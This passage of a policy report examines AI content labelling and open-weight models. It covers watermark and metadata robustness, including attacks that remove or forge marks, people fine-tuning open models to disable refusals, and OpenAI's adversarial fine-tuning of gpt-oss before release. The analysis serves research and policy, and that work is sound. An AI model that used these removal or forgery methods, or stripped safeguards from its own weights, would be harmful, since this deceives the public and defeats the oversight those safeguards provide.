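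Metadata is easy to lose because it is separate from the visible picture. Uploading, screenshotting, resizing or converting a file can remove or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A journalist at The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its metadata or lost it depending on how it was saved, so someone could easily remove the metadata without knowing it existed.

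### Tests of online platforms

The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained a C2PA record, and posted it to eight social platforms using their default settings. According to the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the record on the video or let users see it, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was AI-generated.

The publication Indicator has run two audits of how often platforms label AI content. In the first, from October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

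For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures had mundane causes. IPTC explains that Meta AI recorded the origin of its images in a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

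Companies can fix these problems by agreeing on which fields to read and showing users the result. California's duties for large platforms, which start in January 2027, address these problems directly. Both audits took place before the European and Californian marking duties began, so they measure what voluntary promises achieved.

### Watermarks in images and sound

An image watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses for all its AI-generated images, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes a finished picture in ways people are not meant to notice. The decoder calculates a score for whether the mark is present, and can also read a hidden string of bits that helps identify where the picture came from. Google trains both networks on cropped,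 compressed or otherwise altered pictures so that they learn to use marks that survive these alterations.

Designers have to balance how visible the mark is, how well it survives changes to the picture and how much information it holds. A stronger mark survives better but is more likely to spoil the picture. In Google's tests, StegaStamp, an older method, withstood added noise and loss of image quality extremely well, but human raters noticed more flaws in the pictures it marked than in those marked by any rival method.

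Google tested a version of SynthID that it offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of ordinary editing, including rotation, colour filters, compression and overlaid text. The researchers set the detection threshold so that about 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be wrongly identified as marked. SynthID detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. With edits of random strength, the seven rival systems detected between about 66% and 91%. Google chose the edits and had designed its system to withstand them, which may have helped it. Even so, this is strong evidence that a well-made watermark can survive normal use.

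It is much weaker evidence about whether labels survive deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible and say they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) covered both kinds of threat. It tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 kinds of alteration, using 2,000 source images to produce more than 2.8 million altered ones. No method survived every alteration, but many recent ones survived moderate compression, blurring, brightness changes and small crops. Rotating a picture by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise durable marks, because the decoder could no longer align the pattern. The most damaging alteration was having another AI model redraw the picture, which replaced most of the original detail.

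Marks that an image generator builds in while creating a picture survived redrawing much better than marks added afterwards, but even these can fail against an attack designed for them. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) tested a more targeted attack on four methods, including Gaussian Shading, one of the best at surviving redrawing in the WARP tests. The paper measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen marked picture a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, which would be 0.5 if the detector were guessing. After the attack, all four methods scored below 0.1, so the detector usually rated an attacked picture as less likely to carry a mark than an unmarked one.

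Watermarks can also interfere with one another. Abud and colleagues found that applying the same method a second time usually erased the first mark, unless the two marks used different secret keys. Marks made with different methods interfered less with each other. Companies that share a watermarking system would therefore be wise to use separate keys.

A provider that discovers a weakness in its watermark can update the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in pictures that other people already hold. It must also keep recognising old versions of the watermark for as long as those pictures matter.

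Sound watermarks work similarly. Software changes a recording in ways listeners cannot hear, typically as the AI system creates it, according to the review *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025). OpenAI added Google's SynthID to its generated audio in July 2026, two months after adding it to images. The published evidence on sound is less encouraging than Google's results for images. *SoK* (2025) classified 22 audio watermarking schemes and tested recent ones that their designers had described as robust. None withstood every distortion, a demanding standard that none of the image watermarks in the WARP tests met either.

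### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes a widely studied scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding text, and normally a secret key, to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It raises the score of every token on the list by a fixed amount, so the model picks those tokens more often. The list changes from one token to the next, so readers see no obvious pattern.

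A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens and works out whether there are too many to be a coincidence. The usual measure, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the green count typically differs from γT by chance.

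Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each token, so γ is 0.5. Chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the detector reports a watermark. In theory, only about one unmarked text in 32,000 would score above that threshold.

Now suppose someone replaces half of the tokens at random. The 100 original tokens that remain include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include about 50. The total falls to 115 and z to about 2.1, so the detector no longer reports a watermark.

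This calculation overstates how well the watermark survives because it assumes that the green lists stay the same. In practice, they depend on the preceding text, so changing one word can also change the list for the next. If each list depends on only the word before it, a token still carries the watermark signal only when both it and the previous word survive. About a quarter of tokens do, and the expected z falls to about 1.1.

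The detector's operator could lower the threshold to 2 to catch more edited texts, but about 2.3% of unmarked texts would then be flagged too. A university that checked 100,000 honestly written essays would wrongly flag about 2,300 of them, compared with about three at a threshold of 4.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a 50-token text scores only about 2.1, and a text needs about 178 tokens to reach 4. The 200-token minimum in the EU's Code of Practice is therefore reasonable for a watermark of this strength. Some longer texts are also hard to mark, because if a question has only one correct answer in one correct form, the model cannot favour green tokens without getting it wrong.

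Young and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable to paraphrasing by a person or a program. OpenAI extended its marking to text in October 2026, but only in the EU, where the AI Act requires it.

### Whether any watermark can resist a determined remover

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark without making the output significantly worse. The theorem covers images as well as text, and it holds even if the attacker does not know the secret key or which watermark the provider uses.

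The proof assumes that the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another;
- make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, if repeated, can lead from any good answer to any other within a practical number of steps.

A useful watermark detector rarely flags unmarked work, so marked answers must be a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. If an attacker keeps making small changes to a marked answer and rejects any that reduce quality, the result eventually has so little connection to the original that it is no more likely to match the watermark than an answer from someone else.

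Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5, and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, acting as a judge, slightly preferred the original texts, but the researchers asked it only about texts from which they had successfully removed the watermark.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, so critics have focused on whether real attackers can meet them. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They ran seven kinds of repeated editing, with limits of between 100 and 1,000 steps, and used language models to identify which of two original texts each edited text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the edited texts were still connected to their originals. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human reviewers, and its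 mistakes would accumulate over hundreds of edits.

Attacks on three text watermarks removed the mark 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers found that about 60% of the successfully attacked texts they checked had become worse, which reduced the estimated success rate to about 10%. The most successful combination of attack and watermark still reached 49%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into any other. If a good story about a shipwreck were changed into a good story about a wedding one phrase at a time, some of the versions in between would almost certainly make no sense.

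These are good reasons to think removal is harder in practice than the theorem suggests, but they don't show that watermarks are secure. The study used ten volunteer reviewers and three watermarks. Better automatic judges would help attackers. A 10% success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, although they would need access to a detector to know which attempt had worked.

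The theorem is also limited because the attacker may end up with a different answer of equal quality. That is fine for a student who needs any good essay, but someone spreading a particular false claim needs the new text to make the same claim.

The dispute is therefore about how much effort removal takes. Nobody has shown how to build a mark that will always survive, and Young and colleagues say the "permanent" disclosures some lawmakers ask for are technically infeasible. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion because it has to comply with such laws, but the removal tests support the conclusion.

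### False matches and forged marks

A detector can also report a mark that the provider never added. The z-score used for text is only an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that it produces somewhat more false matches than theory predicts. Google avoids a similar problem with images by testing its decoder on real marked and unmarked pictures and setting the threshold from those results.

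As with filters, even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. At the 0.1% rate in Google's tests, a platform that checked 100 million genuine pictures would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

Forgery is more troubling because the forger can choose whom to harm, for example by discrediting a genuine photograph or blaming a company for a picture that its model did not make. In the same tests of targeted attacks, *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* found that one leaked picture carrying the mark was enough to forge it on others. For several methods, the AUC was close to 1.0, meaning the detector almost always gave the forged pictures higher scores than ordinary ones.

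A label can mislead without being forged. Young and colleagues describe someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the background of a genuine news photograph. The tool correctly adds its mark, and a simple detector then reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. A better checking tool would show the original picture and the area that changed, so readers could see how little AI had altered.

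Google suggests requiring a second match before attributing a picture to its models. Its system could compare the picture with stored fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of images the company has generated. A forged watermark alone would then not be enough. But storing and searching fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows.

California requires providers to offer a public tool for detecting the marks, but attackers can use the same tool to check whether they have successfully removed or forged one. Young and colleagues recommend that providers add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a watermark detector public.

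### Why a missing mark proves little

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, of which AI made 500. If 60% of the AI pictures carry a mark that the newspaper's tools can read, the tools will identify 300 of them. Of the other 700 pictures, 200 are also AI-made. Finding no mark therefore reduces the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from proof that AI didn't make it.

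In general, if p is the share of pictures that AI made and m is the share of those with a readable mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is:

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

This ignores the small number of false matches. The table keeps p at 50% and changes only m.

| AI pictures with a readable mark | AI pictures without one | Genuine pictures | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
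|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 60% | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| 10% | 450 | 500 | 47% |

The last row is the most relevant to deliberate deception. People passing off a fake as genuine can choose a service that adds no mark, remove the mark, or run downloaded software with the marking disabled, so marks will be least common on the pictures a newspaper most needs to identify. A newspaper that relied on an average across all AI pictures, most of which nobody is trying to disguise, would be too confident that an unmarked picture is genuine.

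For this reason, OpenAI's public checking tool gives no result on whether OpenAI's systems made a picture if it finds no metadata or watermark.

As marks become more common, people may also become more likely to mistake genuine pictures for fakes. Young and colleagues expect people to grow suspicious of pictures that have no record of where they came from. That would harm people with genuine evidence, such as a witness who films a human rights abuse on an old phone.

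### The case for labels

Most of these weaknesses matter only when someone wants to deceive. Many people who make AI pictures don't, and have no reason to remove a label. Someone might post an AI picture of a flooded city with a caption explaining that it's a joke. Another user reposts it without the caption, and a third takes it for news. Nobody has tried to remove the watermark, so Google's results for ordinary editing apply, and a platform that checked for the watermark could warn the third user.

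Labels also help against people who intend to deceive but have little skill or time. Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can make it more expensive or inconvenient to produce misinformation or cheat on assignments, and can help developers keep AI output out of the training data for new models. A company investigating a fraud can also use a surviving mark to trace a file's origin, even if the mark would not be clear enough to show to the public.

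Using metadata and a watermark together makes losing both less likely, because they tend to fail for different reasons. A screenshot discards the metadata but usually leaves a good watermark readable. Suppose ordinary sharing destroys the metadata in 70% of cases and the watermark in 10%. If the failures are independent, both are lost in only 7% of cases. The benefit is smaller against a determined attacker, who would try to remove both. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat every current method.

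A provider can gain more by linking the two. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* explains that a watermark can point to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checking tool can recover the details after a platform has stripped them from the file. If the file matches the hash in the recovered record, the tool can confirm the picture's origin and that nobody has changed it.

If the platform has compressed the picture, the hash will no longer match. The tool can still report that the watermark points to an AI provider's record, but it cannot tell from the hash whether the platform only reduced the file size or someone altered what the picture shows. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 justified high confidence. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence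 results, and that investigators get access to the rest.

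## Models whose weights anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer recall copies, update filters, see how people use the model or stop it from running. Anyone with a copy can retrain it. Some safeguards stop working at once, and others last until someone trains them away. In tests, the safeguard that has lasted longest is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. California is trying to use licences and download sites to ensure that downloaded generators keep labelling their output as AI-made, but neither method does much about anonymous users who already have a copy.

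### Which safeguards survive release

When a developer releases a model's weights, the first controls it loses are those on its own servers. For downloaded copies, it has no accounts to suspend and can't examine requests for signs of abuse. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Casper and colleagues add that even researchers struggle to find out how far an open model has spread and what people do with it. A download count doesn't show whether a copy is unused on a laptop or running a service with a million customers.

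Anyone who downloads the model can stop running its filters just as quickly, although a business that offers the model to customers has good reasons to keep them.

The same goes for most watermarks. A green-list text watermark comes from the software that picks each word, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Researchers can also build a mark into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour or as a faint pattern in the numbers. These marks are harder to remove, but they mainly help identify the model and don't necessarily label the pictures it makes.

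Downloaded weights include the effects of refusal training, but this gives little protection, partly because one person can undo the training and share the altered model. Other users may then need no skill to get an unrestricted model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The EU's nudification ban allows for this by requiring less of open-source providers once people have got past their safeguards.

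Unlearning and data filtering also travel with the weights, but they differ greatly in how long they last.

| Safeguard | What happens after release | Effort needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, account bans and monitoring | Lapse at once | None |
| Filters, and watermarks added by separate software | Lapse for anyone who leaves them out | Very little |
| Refusal training | Lasts until someone retrains the model | Little, and none for people who download an altered copy |
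| Ordinary unlearning | Usually fails within dozens of retraining steps | Little |
| Tamper-resistant training | Has lasted several hundred steps in outside tests | Perhaps an hour of computing |
| Data filtering | Has lasted 10,000 steps for narrow biological knowledge | Many hours of computing and suitable training text |

The last row comes from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and its result doesn't hold for every ability. For example, Moonshot cut some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model kept most of its hacking skill.

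### How long tamper-resistant training lasts

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive later fine-tuning. In one common approach, the developer simulates the attack by retraining a temporary copy of the model on forbidden material, then adjusts the original weights so that the same retraining would restore less of the capability the safeguard blocks.

This approach teaches the model to resist mainly the attacks it rehearses, and according to Casper and colleagues, each such method rehearses only a narrow class of attacks. They suggest rehearsing a wider variety or starting during pre-training, but they think it possible that no method applied after pre-training can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

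Developers of these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers have attacked the same kinds of defence, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is a model that withstood several hundred steps. But one step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps of 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. The gap is real, but it may be smaller than the raw numbers suggest, and a developer could make a defence sound stronger by counting examples instead of steps.

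*TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because research teams choose different attacks, assumptions and measurements. It offers a shared set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. Some are hostile, and others are ordinary fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards by accident. Shared tests would let a regulator compare different developers' claims, but developers could then design defences to pass them.

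Several hundred steps of retraining is a low barrier. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* retraining runs, 300 steps would take about half an hour on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. They consider it unclear how much a shortage of training material would hinder attackers. Defences that withstand repeated retraining tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

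### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that attackers will defeat its safeguards, and then measure what they would gain, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

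The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then spent most of their effort making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist problems and on using a web browser. The trained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight rival, with web browsing. Human experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

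The hacking results were weaker. Training gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges made little difference, and neither it nor o3 could break into a simulated network without hints. The trained model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that it mainly lacked general skill at long tasks rather than knowledge of hacking.

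That finding is no longer much reassurance about open models. Models have become much better at long tasks in general since August 2025, and in Moonshot's tests Kimi K3.1 Pro took control of four out of five programs. The tests were different, so the scores aren't comparable, but a current open model may no longer fail for the same reasons.

The study also casts doubt on partial data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It did not make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on biology. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, lacked the targeted knowledge after researchers removed every document that their screening flagged. Both efforts would comply with a law that merely required developers to "filter" training data.

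OpenAI, which was assessing its own product, concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models. The comparison is somewhat biased against gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give its rivals the same hostile training. But the tests may also have understated the danger, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting the filtered documents back.

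Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Most developers tested only the version they published, but a determined attacker would use a modified one. OpenAI accepts in its model card that testing an open release should include the ways someone could feasibly modify it.

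### California's duty to act against licensees

California's AI Transparency Act originally relied on licences to keep hidden disclosures in the output of generators that other people ran. Under the California Business and Professions Code, a provider had to require its licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these disclosures. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

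SB 1000 ended that rule on 30 September 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have made the rule stricter by cutting the deadline to 48 hours, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Under the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, a provider has 72 hours to act once it knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies. The provider must either end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies, and to report which it did. If the provider receives no satisfactory report, it must inform the state attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes this as a process of notice, remediation and reporting.

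Suppose an advertising studio in Sacramento downloads an image generator and disables the part that adds the disclosure. The developer learns of this at nine on a Monday morning and sends a notice at the deadline, nine on Thursday. The studio then has until nine the following Monday. A week at most is quick for a legal remedy, but the studio's copy will still work during and after it, because the law can only give the studio a reason to stop using the generator.

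The duty is therefore useful against identifiable businesses with something to lose. It does much less about anonymous users, because it applies only if the developer knows of the change and can identify who made it. SB 1000 also states that developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. This is fair to small developers, who could hardly trace every download, but it means developers will rarely have to act if they don't check how their models are used.

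The penalties for licensees are light. The old act let government lawyers ask a court to order a licensee to stop using the system after its license was revoked, but SB 1000 replaced that clause. A licensee that ignores a notice can still owe $5,000 per violation. However, the rule that counts each day as a new violation lists only providers, large platforms and device manufacturers, so the studio might argue that it owed $5,000 in total.

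#### Whether open-source licences allow it

In June 2026 GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing compulsory revocation of open-source licences. They argued that these licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing permission. They also considered revocation unnecessary, since the law already covered developers who modified and deployed a system. They proposed following the EU's Code of Practice, which lets open-source developers describe good practice in their documentation.

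Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected this. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, made three points:

- The widely used AI systems are not open source, so the conflict is imaginary.
- Permissive licences such as the MIT licence are irrevocable, but they let a distributor add further terms, which could include California's.
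- The GPL, a licence that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, already ends when someone violates it, and it forbids people from passing on software if other legal duties prevent them from meeting its terms.

The first point is probably right about the leading chatbots. But Microsoft published its VibeVoice speech generator under a permissive licence, and SB 1000 now covers public generators of any size. The second point helps with future releases if the developer adds the term before anyone downloads the model, but not with copies already released under an unmodified licence. The GPL clause that Kühn quotes restricts "conveying" software, which means passing it on, so it might not stop the studio from using its altered copy in its own office.

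WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses, supported compulsory termination of licences. It argued that once a system has left the provider's control, ending the licence is the only way to stop a licensee that removes the disclosures. It also reported that provenance information already tends to disappear after a provider creates the content, when licensees strip it or intermediaries reprocess files.

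WITNESS overstated how much depends on the licence. A company that alters a generator and offers it to the public in California probably counts as a provider itself, now that SB 1000 has removed the million-user threshold. The attorney general could then pursue it directly and seek daily penalties. The licence matters more for someone like the Sacramento studio, which uses the altered generator privately and sells only the pictures.

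The final version largely avoids the licensing dispute. A developer can leave an irrevocable licence in place and send a notice, and state law then imposes the duty to repair the system or stop using it. This is better than forcing developers to revoke permissions they may have no legal power to revoke.

### California's duty on download sites

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not add the disclosures California requires. The law defines a hosting platform as a website or app that offers a system's source code or model weights for download, whether or not it charges. This plainly includes GitHub and Hugging Face, so both had a direct interest in the debate over SB 1000.

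The first versions were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes a draft that lacked the word "knowingly", so a platform could have broken the law by hosting a system it had never examined. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected to legislating "before the tools for compliance are widely available". Adding "knowingly" partly met that objection, because a platform no longer has to test everything people upload.

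The platforms could not easily do so anyway. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break the sites' rules, because there are so many models and people keep uploading new ones. Researchers have developed methods for telling from the weights alone which model another descends from. A platform that had removed an unmarked generator could use such a method to look for renamed copies. But the law doesn't require that search, and it doesn't specify whether a user's complaint is enough to give a platform knowledge.

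It is also unclear which downloads would comply. The software around the weights attaches metadata to a picture, so a developer could publish weights with a program that adds the disclosure, and a user could then run the weights without that program. The platform has probably still complied, because the system "places" disclosures as published, even though users can easily avoid the label. If the law instead required a mark that no user could disable, platforms might have to remove nearly every open image generator.

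The duty can change which versions most people find first. If the main download sites offer generators with marking switched on, people who don't want to deceive anyone will mostly leave it on, and their pictures will carry labels. Removing unmarked versions will also inconvenience casual users. The duty won't affect copies on private computers, and a site outside California may ignore it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

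If legislators wait to see what closed models can do, they have only until open models catch up to act. Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the delay at 6 to 12 months. Those studies are now old, and the gap depends on the task. On one programming test in October 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 was not the strongest closed model, and one programming test is little evidence of how models compare in biology or hacking.

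If open models match a closed model's dangerous ability within 6 to 12 months, legislators have too little time to start writing a law after the closed model shows it. The EU's nudification ban took about eleven months from the Grok scandal to its first day in force, and that was fast because legislators could add it to a package already under negotiation. California took about two years to bring its original labelling act into operation. The law therefore has to exist beforehand and apply once tests find the ability.

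The delay is more useful to people who defend against misuse. When a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, its developer can give it to the maintainers of important software first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The maintainers then have some months to fix the flaws they find before anyone can download a similar tool. Testers can use the same months to learn which abilities to look for in the next open release.

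Published comparisons can also make the delay look longer than it is, because they usually score models as released, while an attacker can add training and tools. In OpenAI's biology tests, hostile training raised gpt-oss's scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The lower end of the range is therefore the safer figure for legislators to plan around, though even that may be too long for some tasks.

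### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power and lets more people scrutinize models. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model in ways that a company would not normally allow on its own servers. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the most advanced. Deeb and Roger needed access to model weights to test whether unlearning removes facts, because their test involved retraining. In its comments on SB 1047, Mozilla described open source as one of the clearest ways to reduce risk and bias.

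Open weights also protect users from losing access. Anthropic's customers went 18 days without Fable 5 because the company obeyed a government order, but a business that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on the developer or its relations with the US government. These users choose open models for this independence, which also makes the models hard to control.

People who favour limits before release mostly don't dispute these benefits, but they argue that mistakes with open models are permanent. If a closed model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open model can't, so they have to be right before release about every later modification, including ones nobody has invented yet.

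Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. OpenAI gave considerable weight to marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already download. Moonshot used a similar standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available. But if each developer is allowed to exceed the best existing open model by 3 points on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model could score 30 points higher after ten releases, although no single release added much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

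An American law against releasing dangerous weights would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. It could keep American companies from publishing the most capable open model and American sites from hosting it, which might delay the model's spread but would not prevent it. Supporters of open release can fairly ask whether such a law would mainly move research and customers to foreign models.

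The evidence supports limiting some releases but not banning all of them. The case for limiting a release is strongest when tests on a retrained copy show that the model would help people cause mass deaths and no comparable model is available. The case is weak for the many open models that add nothing dangerous, because banning them would give up their benefits without making anyone safer.

Developers also have options between a closed service and a full release. They can offer a model to a small group, then to the public through their own servers, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to add further stages:

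- The developer can keep some layers of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small.
- It can lock the model to approved hardware, which is expensive and might exclude smaller developers and users.
- It can encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs that the developer has also encrypted. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, less than a thousandth of the size of gpt-oss-120b.

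For now, ordinary staged release is the most practical option. If Microsoft had first offered VibeVoice-TTS only through its own servers, it could have ended everyone's access when it saw how people were using the tool, and there would have been no public copy to repost.

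## Earlier laws that required technology before it existed

Legislators sometimes require technology that nobody can yet supply, expecting the requirement to make companies develop it, which lawyers call technology-forcing. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 did this for car exhaust, and cars became far cleaner, though years later than Congress had ordered. Two newer laws, on child abuse material in private messages and on drunk driving, have produced much less progress. The exhaust rule is good evidence that a law can sometimes reasonably demand what cannot yet be done, but it had advantages that many AI mandates lack.

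### Car exhaust and the catalytic converter

On 31 December 1970 Congress required new cars, starting with the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 rules allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the corresponding limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. A car with no emission controls emitted about 87 grams of carbon monoxide and 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons per mile.

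Congress had reason to doubt that the industry would act without pressure. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) recounts that the government sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. In 1967, the health secretary had testified that the technology tended to "meander along" until regulation sped up its development.

The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which sits in the exhaust system. Exhaust gas flows over a surface coated with a metal such as platinum, which helps the pollutants react with oxygen but is not used up. Hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water, and carbon monoxide becomes carbon dioxide:

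2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

The system also injects air into the exhaust so that there is enough oxygen. Lead from petrol makes the converter less effective, so carmakers could not have met the standard without oil companies supplying nearly lead-free petrol. The EPA issued a separate regulation to make this petrol generally available by July 1974.

#### The fight over one more year

Congress let the EPA's administrator suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest, and the company had to have made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The company also had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences and other information must not have indicated that it was. Five manufacturers applied in spring 1972, and the administrator, William Ruckelshaus,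 refused them all.

The evidence for refusing was thin. Manufacturers and their suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles, of which one had met both limits. Nobody had driven a car for 50,000 miles, the distance over which it had to comply. The EPA therefore predicted the result:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, meaning the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass with 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, but fail with 0.75 grams under the Academy's.

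In February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal rejected the companies' argument that only technology that already existed when they applied counted as available. The agency could predict improvements, but it had to show that its method was reliable.

The court also compared the harm each possible mistake would do. An unnecessary one-year delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 rules already required large cuts. Wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. Leventhal thought the government would never shut that industry down and would probably relax the limits at the last minute. That would hurt Ford, which appeared to be ahead of General Motors, because its cars would have stronger controls than the law turned out to require and would perform worse as a result. On this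 view, a limited "safety valve" made it easier to be strict about the standard.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA but doubted that judges could assess the agency's calculations. He wanted the EPA to let companies challenge its methods before it decided. A court would face similar problems if it had to decide whether removing an ability from an AI model was feasible, since much of the evidence would come from the developer.

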